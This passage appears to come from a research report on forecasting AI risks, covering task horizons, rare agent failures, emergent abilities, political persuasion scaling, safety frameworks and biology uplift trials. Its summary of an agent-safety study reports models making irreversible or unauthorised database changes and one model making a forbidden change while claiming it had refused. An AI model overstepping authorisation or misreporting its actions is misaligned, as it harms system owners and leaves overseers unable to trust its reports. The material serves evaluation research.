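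METR also says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They are self-contained, a program can score them, and the people whose times serve as the human baseline knew little about the project, much like new hires. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's capability index with company data on real research work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Extrapolations are weaker evidence than METR's direct measurements, but a gap that large is a good reason not to read a horizon as a forecast of what a model will do in an office or a laboratory.

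METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because the work splits easily into independent pieces. By that standard, the word sums that Sinha and colleagues used are short tasks repeated many times. Harmful projects could be either kind. If a project splits into independent pieces, people can check each one and redo the failures, but each stage of a multi-step cyberattack often depends on the one before.

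### Rare failures in tasks that usually succeed

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But for a system that can delete records or send messages, the failures that remain at 99% reliability may be the most important.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured such failures by running agents repeatedly on 20 tasks in a simulated company database. After each run, a program compared the database with its original state and counted any irreversible change outside the agent's instructions as damage. It also counted changes that the agent could technically undo but had made without the required authorisation. In one task, the agent had to wait for a review board's approval before altering a system. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the nine models tested, did this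 task correctly in 27 of 32 runs and caused damage in the other five.

More capable models did damage on fewer tasks. The smallest model did damage on 7 of the 20 tasks, and the four most capable each did damage on 1. The models also differed in family and training, so capability may not be the cause. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 16% of runs on its one task (95% confidence interval 5% to 33%). At that rate, a tester who ran the task once would have an 84% chance of seeing no damage, and would need about 18 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

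The usual measures of success missed some of the damage. Across seven models on the approval task, the simulation's checker passed 19 of the 39 damaging runs because it checked only the parts of the database that the goal mentioned. An older model, Llama 3.3 70B, made the forbidden change in 12 of its 16 runs while reporting that it had refused, so anyone grading its transcripts would have marked those runs as safe.

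Khurdi wrote the tasks to provoke damage at intermediate rates, so their results don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. All the tasks ran in one simulated environment, and the study's registered plan treated the results for the two Claude models as exploratory. The evidence better supports the narrower finding that an agent can sometimes do damage on a task it usually does well. No model caused damage on every run of any task.

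The formula for long tasks also applies to many runs of a short one. If an agent does damage with probability d on each run, its chance of doing some damage in N independent runs is 1 − (1 − d)ᴺ. Over 1,000 runs, that chance is 63% when d is 1 in 1,000 and about 10% when d is 1 in 10,000. The same drop in d raises the average success rate only from 99.9% to 99.99%, and on most tests both would look like the maximum score. To show with 95% confidence that d is below 1 in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without any damage.

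## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

In 2022, researchers described abilities that large language models had and small ones lacked, with little gradual improvement in between. If dangerous abilities behave this way, a developer can't forecast them by testing smaller models. Researchers have argued since then about how much of this pattern comes from the models rather than from how their answers are scored.

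### Smooth loss and abrupt skills

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its *loss* is lower the more probability it gave to the token that came next. As developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), loss falls smoothly and predictably. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that particular skills can improve much less regularly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the one with 280 billion scored 60%.

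Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where single days are harder to predict than seasonal averages. Loss is averaged over an enormous range of text, and very little of that text is arithmetic, so a model can get much better at arithmetic without visibly changing the average. The models were also far apart in size. Accuracy on addition rose from 8% to 80% between two consecutive GPT-3 models, the larger of which was more than thirteen times the size of the smaller.

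*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of emergence. An ability is *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper lists dozens of examples. Some are techniques, such as asking a model to write out its intermediate steps on maths word problems, which helped only above about 10²³ operations of training compute.

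One of their cases shows that flat performance across model sizes doesn't prove that models have reached a limit. On the Word in Context test, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the changes they had proposed, using about five times Chinchilla's training compute.

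Wei and colleagues also noted that better data can make an ability appear in smaller models. The gains that Zhang and colleagues found among 13-billion-parameter models are consistent with this. Parameter count is therefore a rough measure of capability, especially when comparing models released several years apart.

### Jumps created by the scoring

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring exaggerated some jumps. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the loss on the correct answer improved with size even among models that scored close to chance. They considered scoring an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right.

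Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring was the main cause. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss = (N / c)^α, with α below zero

p = exp(−loss)

Here c is a constant and p is the chance of getting one token right. If an answer has L tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, the expected score is roughly p^L, the same formula as for long tasks. If the score is instead the number of wrong tokens, its expected value is about L(1 − p). The table below assumes a five-token answer and a loss that halves with every tenfold increase in model size.

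| Relative model size | Loss per token | Wrong tokens out of 5 | All 5 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 61% |

The first tenfold increase removes more wrong tokens than any later one, but adds only two points to the strict score. A test with few questions makes the rise look even more sudden. The smallest model in the table gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so it will almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test.

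Multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect. A model gets credit if it gives the right option the highest probability, so a small increase in that probability can turn a score of 0 into a score of 1. The same increase only slightly changes the Brier score, which for a two-option question is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the right option.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on the scoring by rescoring the same model answers. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy jumped as GPT-3 models grew, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. When the researchers added more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance on strict accuracy. Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps on some multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, and these disappeared under the Brier score. The researchers also produced a jump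 in small image-reconstruction networks, whose error fell smoothly with size, by counting an image as a success only if its error was below a cutoff.

Scoring can therefore create a jump, and did so in some of the best-known cases. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not claim that scoring explains every case. They had access to only four sizes of GPT-3 and could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla.

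Other researchers have since reported sudden changes that scoring does not explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, cites sharp transitions in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a finding that performance on certain tasks improves sharply once a model's training loss falls below a threshold, whether or not the measure is continuous. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. Some of this evidence comes from small models or from tracking a single model during training, and a sudden change during training may not appear as a jump between finished models of different sizes.

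### When only the complete result counts

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports a reply from Jason Wei, the first author of the paper on emergent abilities, that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. In many harmful projects, too, only success matters. According to *How good is Mythos?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a certain 32-step simulated network attack, though Claude Opus 4.6 had already come very close. The improvement in steps completed was small, but a network's owner would care more that the number of completed attacks went from none to some.

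A smooth measure is useful for forecasting only if testers choose it in advance and know how it relates to the outcome. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which measures will show a jump. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind suspect some hindsight bias, because researchers may look for a smooth measure only after seeing a jump in the natural one. They add that it may not be possible to predict one measure from the other, and that some outcomes, such as whether a program works, have no obvious partial score.

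Where a good partial score exists, it can show that models are getting closer to success while the strict score is still zero. That would help with Hernández-Orallo's problem of judging a task's difficulty when every model fails it.

### Different seeds, different curves

A training run starts with random parameter values and goes through its data in random order. A number called the *seed* determines both. Because training is expensive, developers usually train one model at each size, so a published curve of ability against size may reflect the seeds as well as the sizes.

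Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured how much the random seed matters. Using hundreds of seeds, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of models that could extend the method to longer sums and one of models that mostly could not. On a similar counting task, performance jumped suddenly as size increased for some seeds and followed an almost straight line for others, although the data and training settings were the same.

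To check whether strict scoring had created the two clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the largest loss on any single token in the answer. Like exact-match scoring, this measure depends on the weakest part of the answer, but it has no cutoff. The two clusters remained.

The average over many seeds can nevertheless rise smoothly. If a share q of runs succeed, with an average score of s, and the rest fail, with an average score of f, then:

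average = q × s + (1 − q) × f

Suppose models from successful training runs score 90% and models from failed runs score 5%. As the share of successful runs rises from 10% to 50% to 90%, the average score rises from about 14% to 48% to 82%, but no single model scores near 48%. A developer who trains one model per size will see a jump whenever one run fails and the run at the next size succeeds. In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

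The upper cluster did appear abruptly in the experiment, when models reached three layers, or two attention heads (parallel processing units) per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for learning the method. Most training runs learned it only at larger sizes, so some models of a given size can learn an ability that most models of that size lack.

They found a similar pattern in larger models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Retraining these from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so they randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds per mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, the smaller model's results split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above, while the larger model scored around or above 25% with every seed. The smaller model's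 split also appeared in its loss, and was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

Since guessing scores 25% on MMLU, the clusters mainly separate models that had learned to give an answer in the required format from models that had not. Learning the format is a smaller step than learning the subject, and better elicitation might remove much of the difference between the clusters. Nobody has trained a leading model hundreds of times, so the size of this effect in such models is unknown. The effect matters more for forecasts than for tests of a finished model, because a test shows which cluster the model is in. But if one developer's model lacks an ability, another developer's model of the same size may have it.

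### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

Shah and colleagues base Google DeepMind's safety approach partly on the assumption that general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, without large jumps. They call this assumption approximate continuity.

Grace and colleagues searched the history of technology for sudden advances and found several that were worth more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Grace still thought such a jump in AI was fairly unlikely. Shah and colleagues explain why jumps should be rare in a field with thousands of researchers. If a problem has many parts that all need solving, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the parts can substitute for each other, total progress is the sum of many contributions, and surprises in different parts partly cancel out.

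The evidence that AI performance is predictable is strongest for broad averages. In one study cited by Shah and colleagues, researchers predicted average error across 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using models with a twentieth of the compute. In another, predictions of aggregate scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU were off by up to 20 points over a tenfold increase in compute. An error that large matters if a score triggers safeguards, because a model forecast to score 30% could score 50%. Dangerous abilities are also narrower than these averages, and Shah and colleagues accept that results on individual tasks are often unpredictable.

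They reply that jumps on individual tasks are seldom extreme, and that most reported jumps are 50 percentage points or less. They found only a few cases in which scores rose from chance level to above 90%, including GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems and GPT-4 on a task chosen to trip up language models. Both jumps followed an increase in training compute of roughly tenfold or more.

Shah and colleagues take threshold effects more seriously than other arguments for future jumps. For example, models might gain many abilities at once when their reasoning reaches a certain level of coherence. They expect these effects to be small, because other technologies also have thresholds and still rarely progress in jumps. They also warn that a new elicitation method, discovered outside the company that developed the models, could suddenly improve models already in public use, giving them abilities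 that tests before release would not have covered.

If the assumption holds, the company can test its safeguards as models improve and prepare for the next several increases in scale, without protecting against arbitrarily capable systems now. Its approach still works with occasional surprises if they are not too large or general, though less predictable progress requires wider safety margins. Shah and colleagues argue that a moderate jump is less dangerous because severe harm requires reliable execution of complex plans. This is less reassuring when an attacker can easily retry. They also expect weaker abilities to limit the effect of a sudden gain in one narrow ability, but this limit would not apply if the new ability was the only one missing.

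### Jumps between releases

Progress can be smooth as compute grows but very uneven over time. Shah and colleagues make no assumption about progress over calendar time, because AI systems that do research could make the inputs to progress grow much faster. Safety frameworks depend more directly on the difference between one model and the next, since developers evaluate individual models. If a developer trains its next model with ten times the compute, capability may change a great deal between evaluations even if it rises smoothly with compute.

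A large jump of this kind occurred in early 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks". *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses Anthropic's graph of its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, and about 161 for Mythos Preview, released on 7 April. At the earlier pace of 15.7 points a year, a gain of 8 points would have taken about six months. The estimate in the title comes from fitted trend lines and is less robust, because it depends on where the new trend starts. Progress looks 4.3 times faster if the trend starts at Opus 4.6, but only 1.9 times faster if it starts one model earlier, at Opus 4.5.

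Judging by the slopes of the two benchmarks compared earlier, a gain of 8 index points in the middle of the curve would raise the expected score from about 30% to 70% on ARC-AGI, and from about 42% to 58% on WeirdML. Two months at the earlier pace would have raised the ARC-AGI score only from about 43% to 57%. These figures are approximate because Anthropic's index is not directly comparable with the public one.

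Mythos Preview may simply have been a larger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic used more compute than its trend would imply, though this is unconfirmed. If so, the jump is compatible with Shah and colleagues' assumption that capability grows continuously with compute, since a larger increase in compute than usual would produce a larger jump between models.

The public did not get access to that jump in capability in April. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and nine days later released Claude Opus 4.7, which it acknowledged was weaker. On Anthropic's index, Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the pre-Mythos trend, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it.

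By August, Anthropic had a stronger internal system, Model 2. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic said Model 2 did not show a jump as large as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work.

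Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The jumps in ability that matter for public misuse are those between models people can use, but jumps to models the public never gets also matter for model theft and for harm from a developer's own use.

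## Political persuasion: measured diminishing returns to model size

Political persuasion is one of the few possible dangers of AI whose response curve researchers can measure directly. They randomly assign people to read a model's message, talk to a model or do neither, then compare the groups' opinions. In these experiments, persuasion has risen gradually with model size, and some other changes have increased it more.

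### Single written messages

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write messages of about 200 words on ten US policy issues. They showed each of 25,982 American adults one of these messages, a human-written message or no message, then asked how much they agreed with the position. The smallest model had 70 million parameters. The largest were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. The other 22 models all received the same fine-tuning, so differences in fine-tuning could not explain differences in persuasiveness among them.

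A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. The effect rose by about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameter count (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm). Differences between individual models were often too small to detect. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages.

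Hackenburg and colleagues put the ceiling for single messages at roughly 12 points. Their preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), gave the same figure, although its main curve was a logarithm, which has no ceiling. For the published version, the researchers also tried curves that level off. One of these fitted best, but the logarithm fitted about equally well. When the researchers predicted each model's result from the others, the average error was 1.40 with the flatter curve and 1.47 with the logarithm. The flatter curve implies that a model 100 times larger than the assumed 300 billion parameters would gain only 1.25 points, whereas extending the original logarithm would add almost 6. The models also had no special training in persuasion, so the ceiling could be higher for models with such training.

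To find out why larger models did better, the researchers scored each message for task completion, meaning whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they adjusted for this score, model size no longer predicted persuasion. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores, so larger models could not become more persuasive by improving task completion. In the preprint, the researchers wrote that task completion appeared to account for the advantage of larger models, but in the published paper they say only that it may. They did not randomise task completion, so it could be standing in for some other quality that improves with size.

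### Conversations

People increasingly talk to models instead of just reading their output. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, therefore tested 19 models in conversations with 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. (In two US studies, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain from interaction.)

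Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, the gain was 1.83 points. Among models with their developers' own post-training (further training after a model has learned from general text), it was only 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85). Differences in post-training may have hidden the effect of size in this group. The 1.59 points are not directly comparable with the 2.9 for single messages, because the earlier study measured size in parameters rather than compute and included tiny models that struggled to write coherently.

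The fitted relation is:

effect = a + 1.59 × log₁₀(C)

Here C is training compute and a is a constant. Multiplying C by 10 always adds 1.59 points, so one more point takes about 4.3 times as much compute, five more take about 1,400 times as much, and ten more take about 2 million times as much. The formula has no ceiling, but budgets run out long before opinions reach the end of a 100-point scale. The relation is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, a common scale for capability. Each additional dollar or chip adds less, but a developer that uses ten times the compute for each new generation of models would gain the same 1.59 points every time.

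### Larger gains from other sources

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what happened when they changed something other than size.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 |
| A hundred times the training compute | 3.19 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.32 |
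| Reward model choosing replies, developers' own models | 0.63 |
| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from OpenAI's post-training. The reward model was a copy of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

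Training for persuasion can therefore make a model more persuasive than a tenfold increase in compute would, and it costs far less, but it doesn't always work that well. The reward model helped the developers' own models much less, and fine-tuning open models on 9,000 persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

Most of the changes that increased persuasion made models include more facts or apparent facts. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. These changes often reduced accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims were probably a by-product, because telling a model to invent information made it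 less accurate but no more persuasive. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

### Newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. On immigration, conversations with the models raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a human campaign video. Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the models' persuasiveness to recent gains in general capability, but their experiments do not isolate the effect of capability. xAI had reported that Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, yet Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models in the later experiment.

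The ranking also depended on the prompt, which is an elicitation problem. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of those four models with a plain prompt, at 20.4 points, and the least persuasive when prompted to use facts, at 11.0. A developer that tested GPT-5 only with the facts prompt, which had worked best in earlier research, would have seriously underestimated its persuasiveness.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with skilled human persuaders. The models beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. In the first two experiments, the models moved opinion by 13.9 points on average, compared with 11.8 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o in the *Levers* study. This comparison is an imperfect measure of progress because all the newer models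 were prompted to give information and the debaters had picked the issues they expected to argue best.

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 37 claims to 74 would add about as much as going from 6 to 12. A better model can't make people read faster, so reading speed may limit how much more persuasive it can be, though it could still choose better arguments.

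### From changed opinions to real harm

A change of opinion in a survey may not change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised signing rates by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points in two experiments. But across models and prompts, attitude change did not significantly correlate with signing (correlations of 0.05 and 0.18). Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. With only 15 and 8 conditions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. Even so, the relationship between model size and attitude change is a poor guide to political action, and nobody has published an equivalent curve for action.

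The effects also fade. In the *Levers* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the expert comparison again after 5 to 10 months. By then, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. A conversation just before an election could therefore matter much more than one held months earlier. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but the researchers did not test this.

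A campaign's total effect depends on how many people it reaches and how much it moves each of them. If a conversation shifts opinion by 12 points, a model trained with ten times the compute would raise the total by about 13%, the same increase the campaign would get by talking to 13% more people. Reaching people is hard, however. The experiments paid participants to talk about politics, and few people may choose to do so for long unpaid. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with large language models*, describe experiments in three countries in which short AI dialogues shifted voters' preferences, with part of the effect lasting more than a month. They also cite an estimate that chatbots were about as persuasive per person as video advertisements, but harder to scale because of the cost of getting voters to use them.

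Personal relationships could raise or lower the risk. All the persuaders in the expert comparison were strangers to their audience, and messages between friends can be unusually effective. The models might therefore not beat a persuader people already trust. In an election, rival campaigns can use the same models, which would offset some of the effect on the result. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the companies that supply the models, because they decide which positions a model will argue for.

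### How safety frameworks treat persuasion

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that persuasion does not meet the framework's specific definition of severe harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also left persuasion out of its new research categories, which cover possible severe risks that do not yet qualify for tracking.

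Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning unconvincing. He reported that OpenAI's own o3 model agreed and recommended restoring persuasion, at least as a research category. The old framework's highest persuasion threshold, which he quotes, described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Measured effects are far below that. In the expert comparison, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to a model, on issues chosen because they were easy to argue. But persuasion that works on far fewer people than the old threshold describes could still do serious harm in a close election, so a model below that threshold is not necessarily safe.

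By contrast, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level (its term for a capability threshold) for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that Google DeepMind presented the new level as a way to apply its research on manipulation. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level exploratory and described experiments that measure both how well a model manipulates people and how often it tries to.

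Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still lists manipulation as a misuse risk. It introduces lower warning levels for some other risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI was still using its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that an upcoming model might meet the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity.

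Post-training makes a persuasion threshold hard to apply. After a post-training run, Google DeepMind uses a model's size and general benchmark scores to help decide whether the new version needs a full reassessment, though it may also run short versions of its risk tests. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o gained 3.5 points in persuasion with no known change in size, so a check based on size would have missed the gain. Detecting such gains reliably would require repeating a test of persuasion itself after post-training, with more than one prompt.

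## Biological weapons: when the obstacle may lie outside the model

Nobody can ethically run an experiment in which people try to build a biological weapon, so researchers give people harmless tasks that need similar skills, then judge how far the results apply to building a weapon. Much of this work happens in a laboratory, where a model can give advice but a person has to carry it out by hand. A better model may therefore give people the knowledge they lack but still leave them unable to do the laboratory work.

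### Knowledge and hands-on skill

Suppose a project has two parts. Someone first has to work out what to do, and succeeds with probability K. They then have to carry out the plan in the laboratory, and if the plan is right, they succeed with probability H. The chance of completing the whole project is:

P = K × H

If models raise K but H stays at 0.1, the overall chance of success can't exceed 10%, because the hands-on laboratory work would still fail nine times out of ten even with a perfect plan.

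| K (right plan) | H (hands-on success) | P (whole project) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 24% |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 30% |

Even when a bottleneck limits the outcome, a model can still help a great deal below that limit. Raising K from 0.2 to 0.8 quadruples the success rate with no change in H. After that, better planning can add only two percentage points before P reaches its outcome ceiling. That ceiling applies to a single attempt. Ten independent attempts at 10% each would give a 65% chance of at least one success, although attempts by the same person are rarely independent.

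Few people doubt that models raise K. The dispute is mostly about whether models also raise H, for example by helping a novice see why an experiment failed, and about how low H was to begin with.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence comes from a trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

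Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks using low-risk materials. Three of the tasks formed the core of a workflow that stood in for making a virus. The researchers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions, and participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

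Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The researchers tested only whether models helped, so the P value of 0.759 means that if models made no difference, about three trials in four would give a result at least this favourable to the models. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, reported in a post for METR (2026) that the outcome surprised most subject experts and forecasters, and that several people lowered their estimates of current risk.

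### Why nine successes settle so little

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so one or two more successes in either group would have noticeably changed the comparison. The success rate in the model group was 0.79 times that in the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models more than doubling it. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed about 13 successes to show a statistically significant benefit.

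Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed, but far fewer did. At the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To raise that chance to 80%, a new trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many.

The researchers also measured partial progress. The model group had a higher completion rate than the internet group at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who gets far into a task also counts at every earlier step. A statistical analysis of how far people got estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. Another analysis, which the researchers designed after seeing the results, pooled all five tasks and estimated that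 AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

The clearest difference was on a task that involved keeping cells alive, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). The model group also succeeded about six days earlier. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger and statistically significant, though attendance could have depended on how well the work was going. The researchers had expected this task to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it without one, so H for this kind of work was higher than expected without models. Models may have raised it further.

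Averages also don't show how much the participants differed. In the internet group, five people completed all three core tasks, which had success rates of 55%, 18% and 12%. If success on one had been unrelated to success on the others, only about 1% of the group, or one person, would have completed all three. Part of the difference arose because people had to pass one of these tasks before starting another, but the same few people also tended to do well throughout. An attacker as able as those few would have a much higher H than the average novice.

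Real attackers would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate tasks into one project, none of which the trial tested. But they might also have more than eight weeks and use the models better. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues could not show that this mattered, since people who used models more, or uploaded more images, did no better on the cell task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

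Earlier trials of this kind had at most about ten participants. In one, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), researchers asked Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had no laboratory experience to carry out a routine experiment, with or without a reasoning model. That paper, too, describes lack of skill as a more common barrier than lack of knowledge for untrained people.

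### Much larger gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from models of the same generation. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with models did better than those with only the internet on seven of eight sets of tasks. The paper reports that they were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

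The 4.16 is an *odds ratio*, the factor by which having models multiplied the odds of success. A 5% success rate is odds of about 0.053 (0.05 / 0.95), and multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or a success rate of about 18%. This fits the study's adjusted figures, in which accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Participants with models therefore gave roughly three and a half times as many correct answers, not 4.16 times as many. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of success rates would be much larger if success were more common. For example, the same odds ratio would raise a 50% success rate to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as many correct answers.

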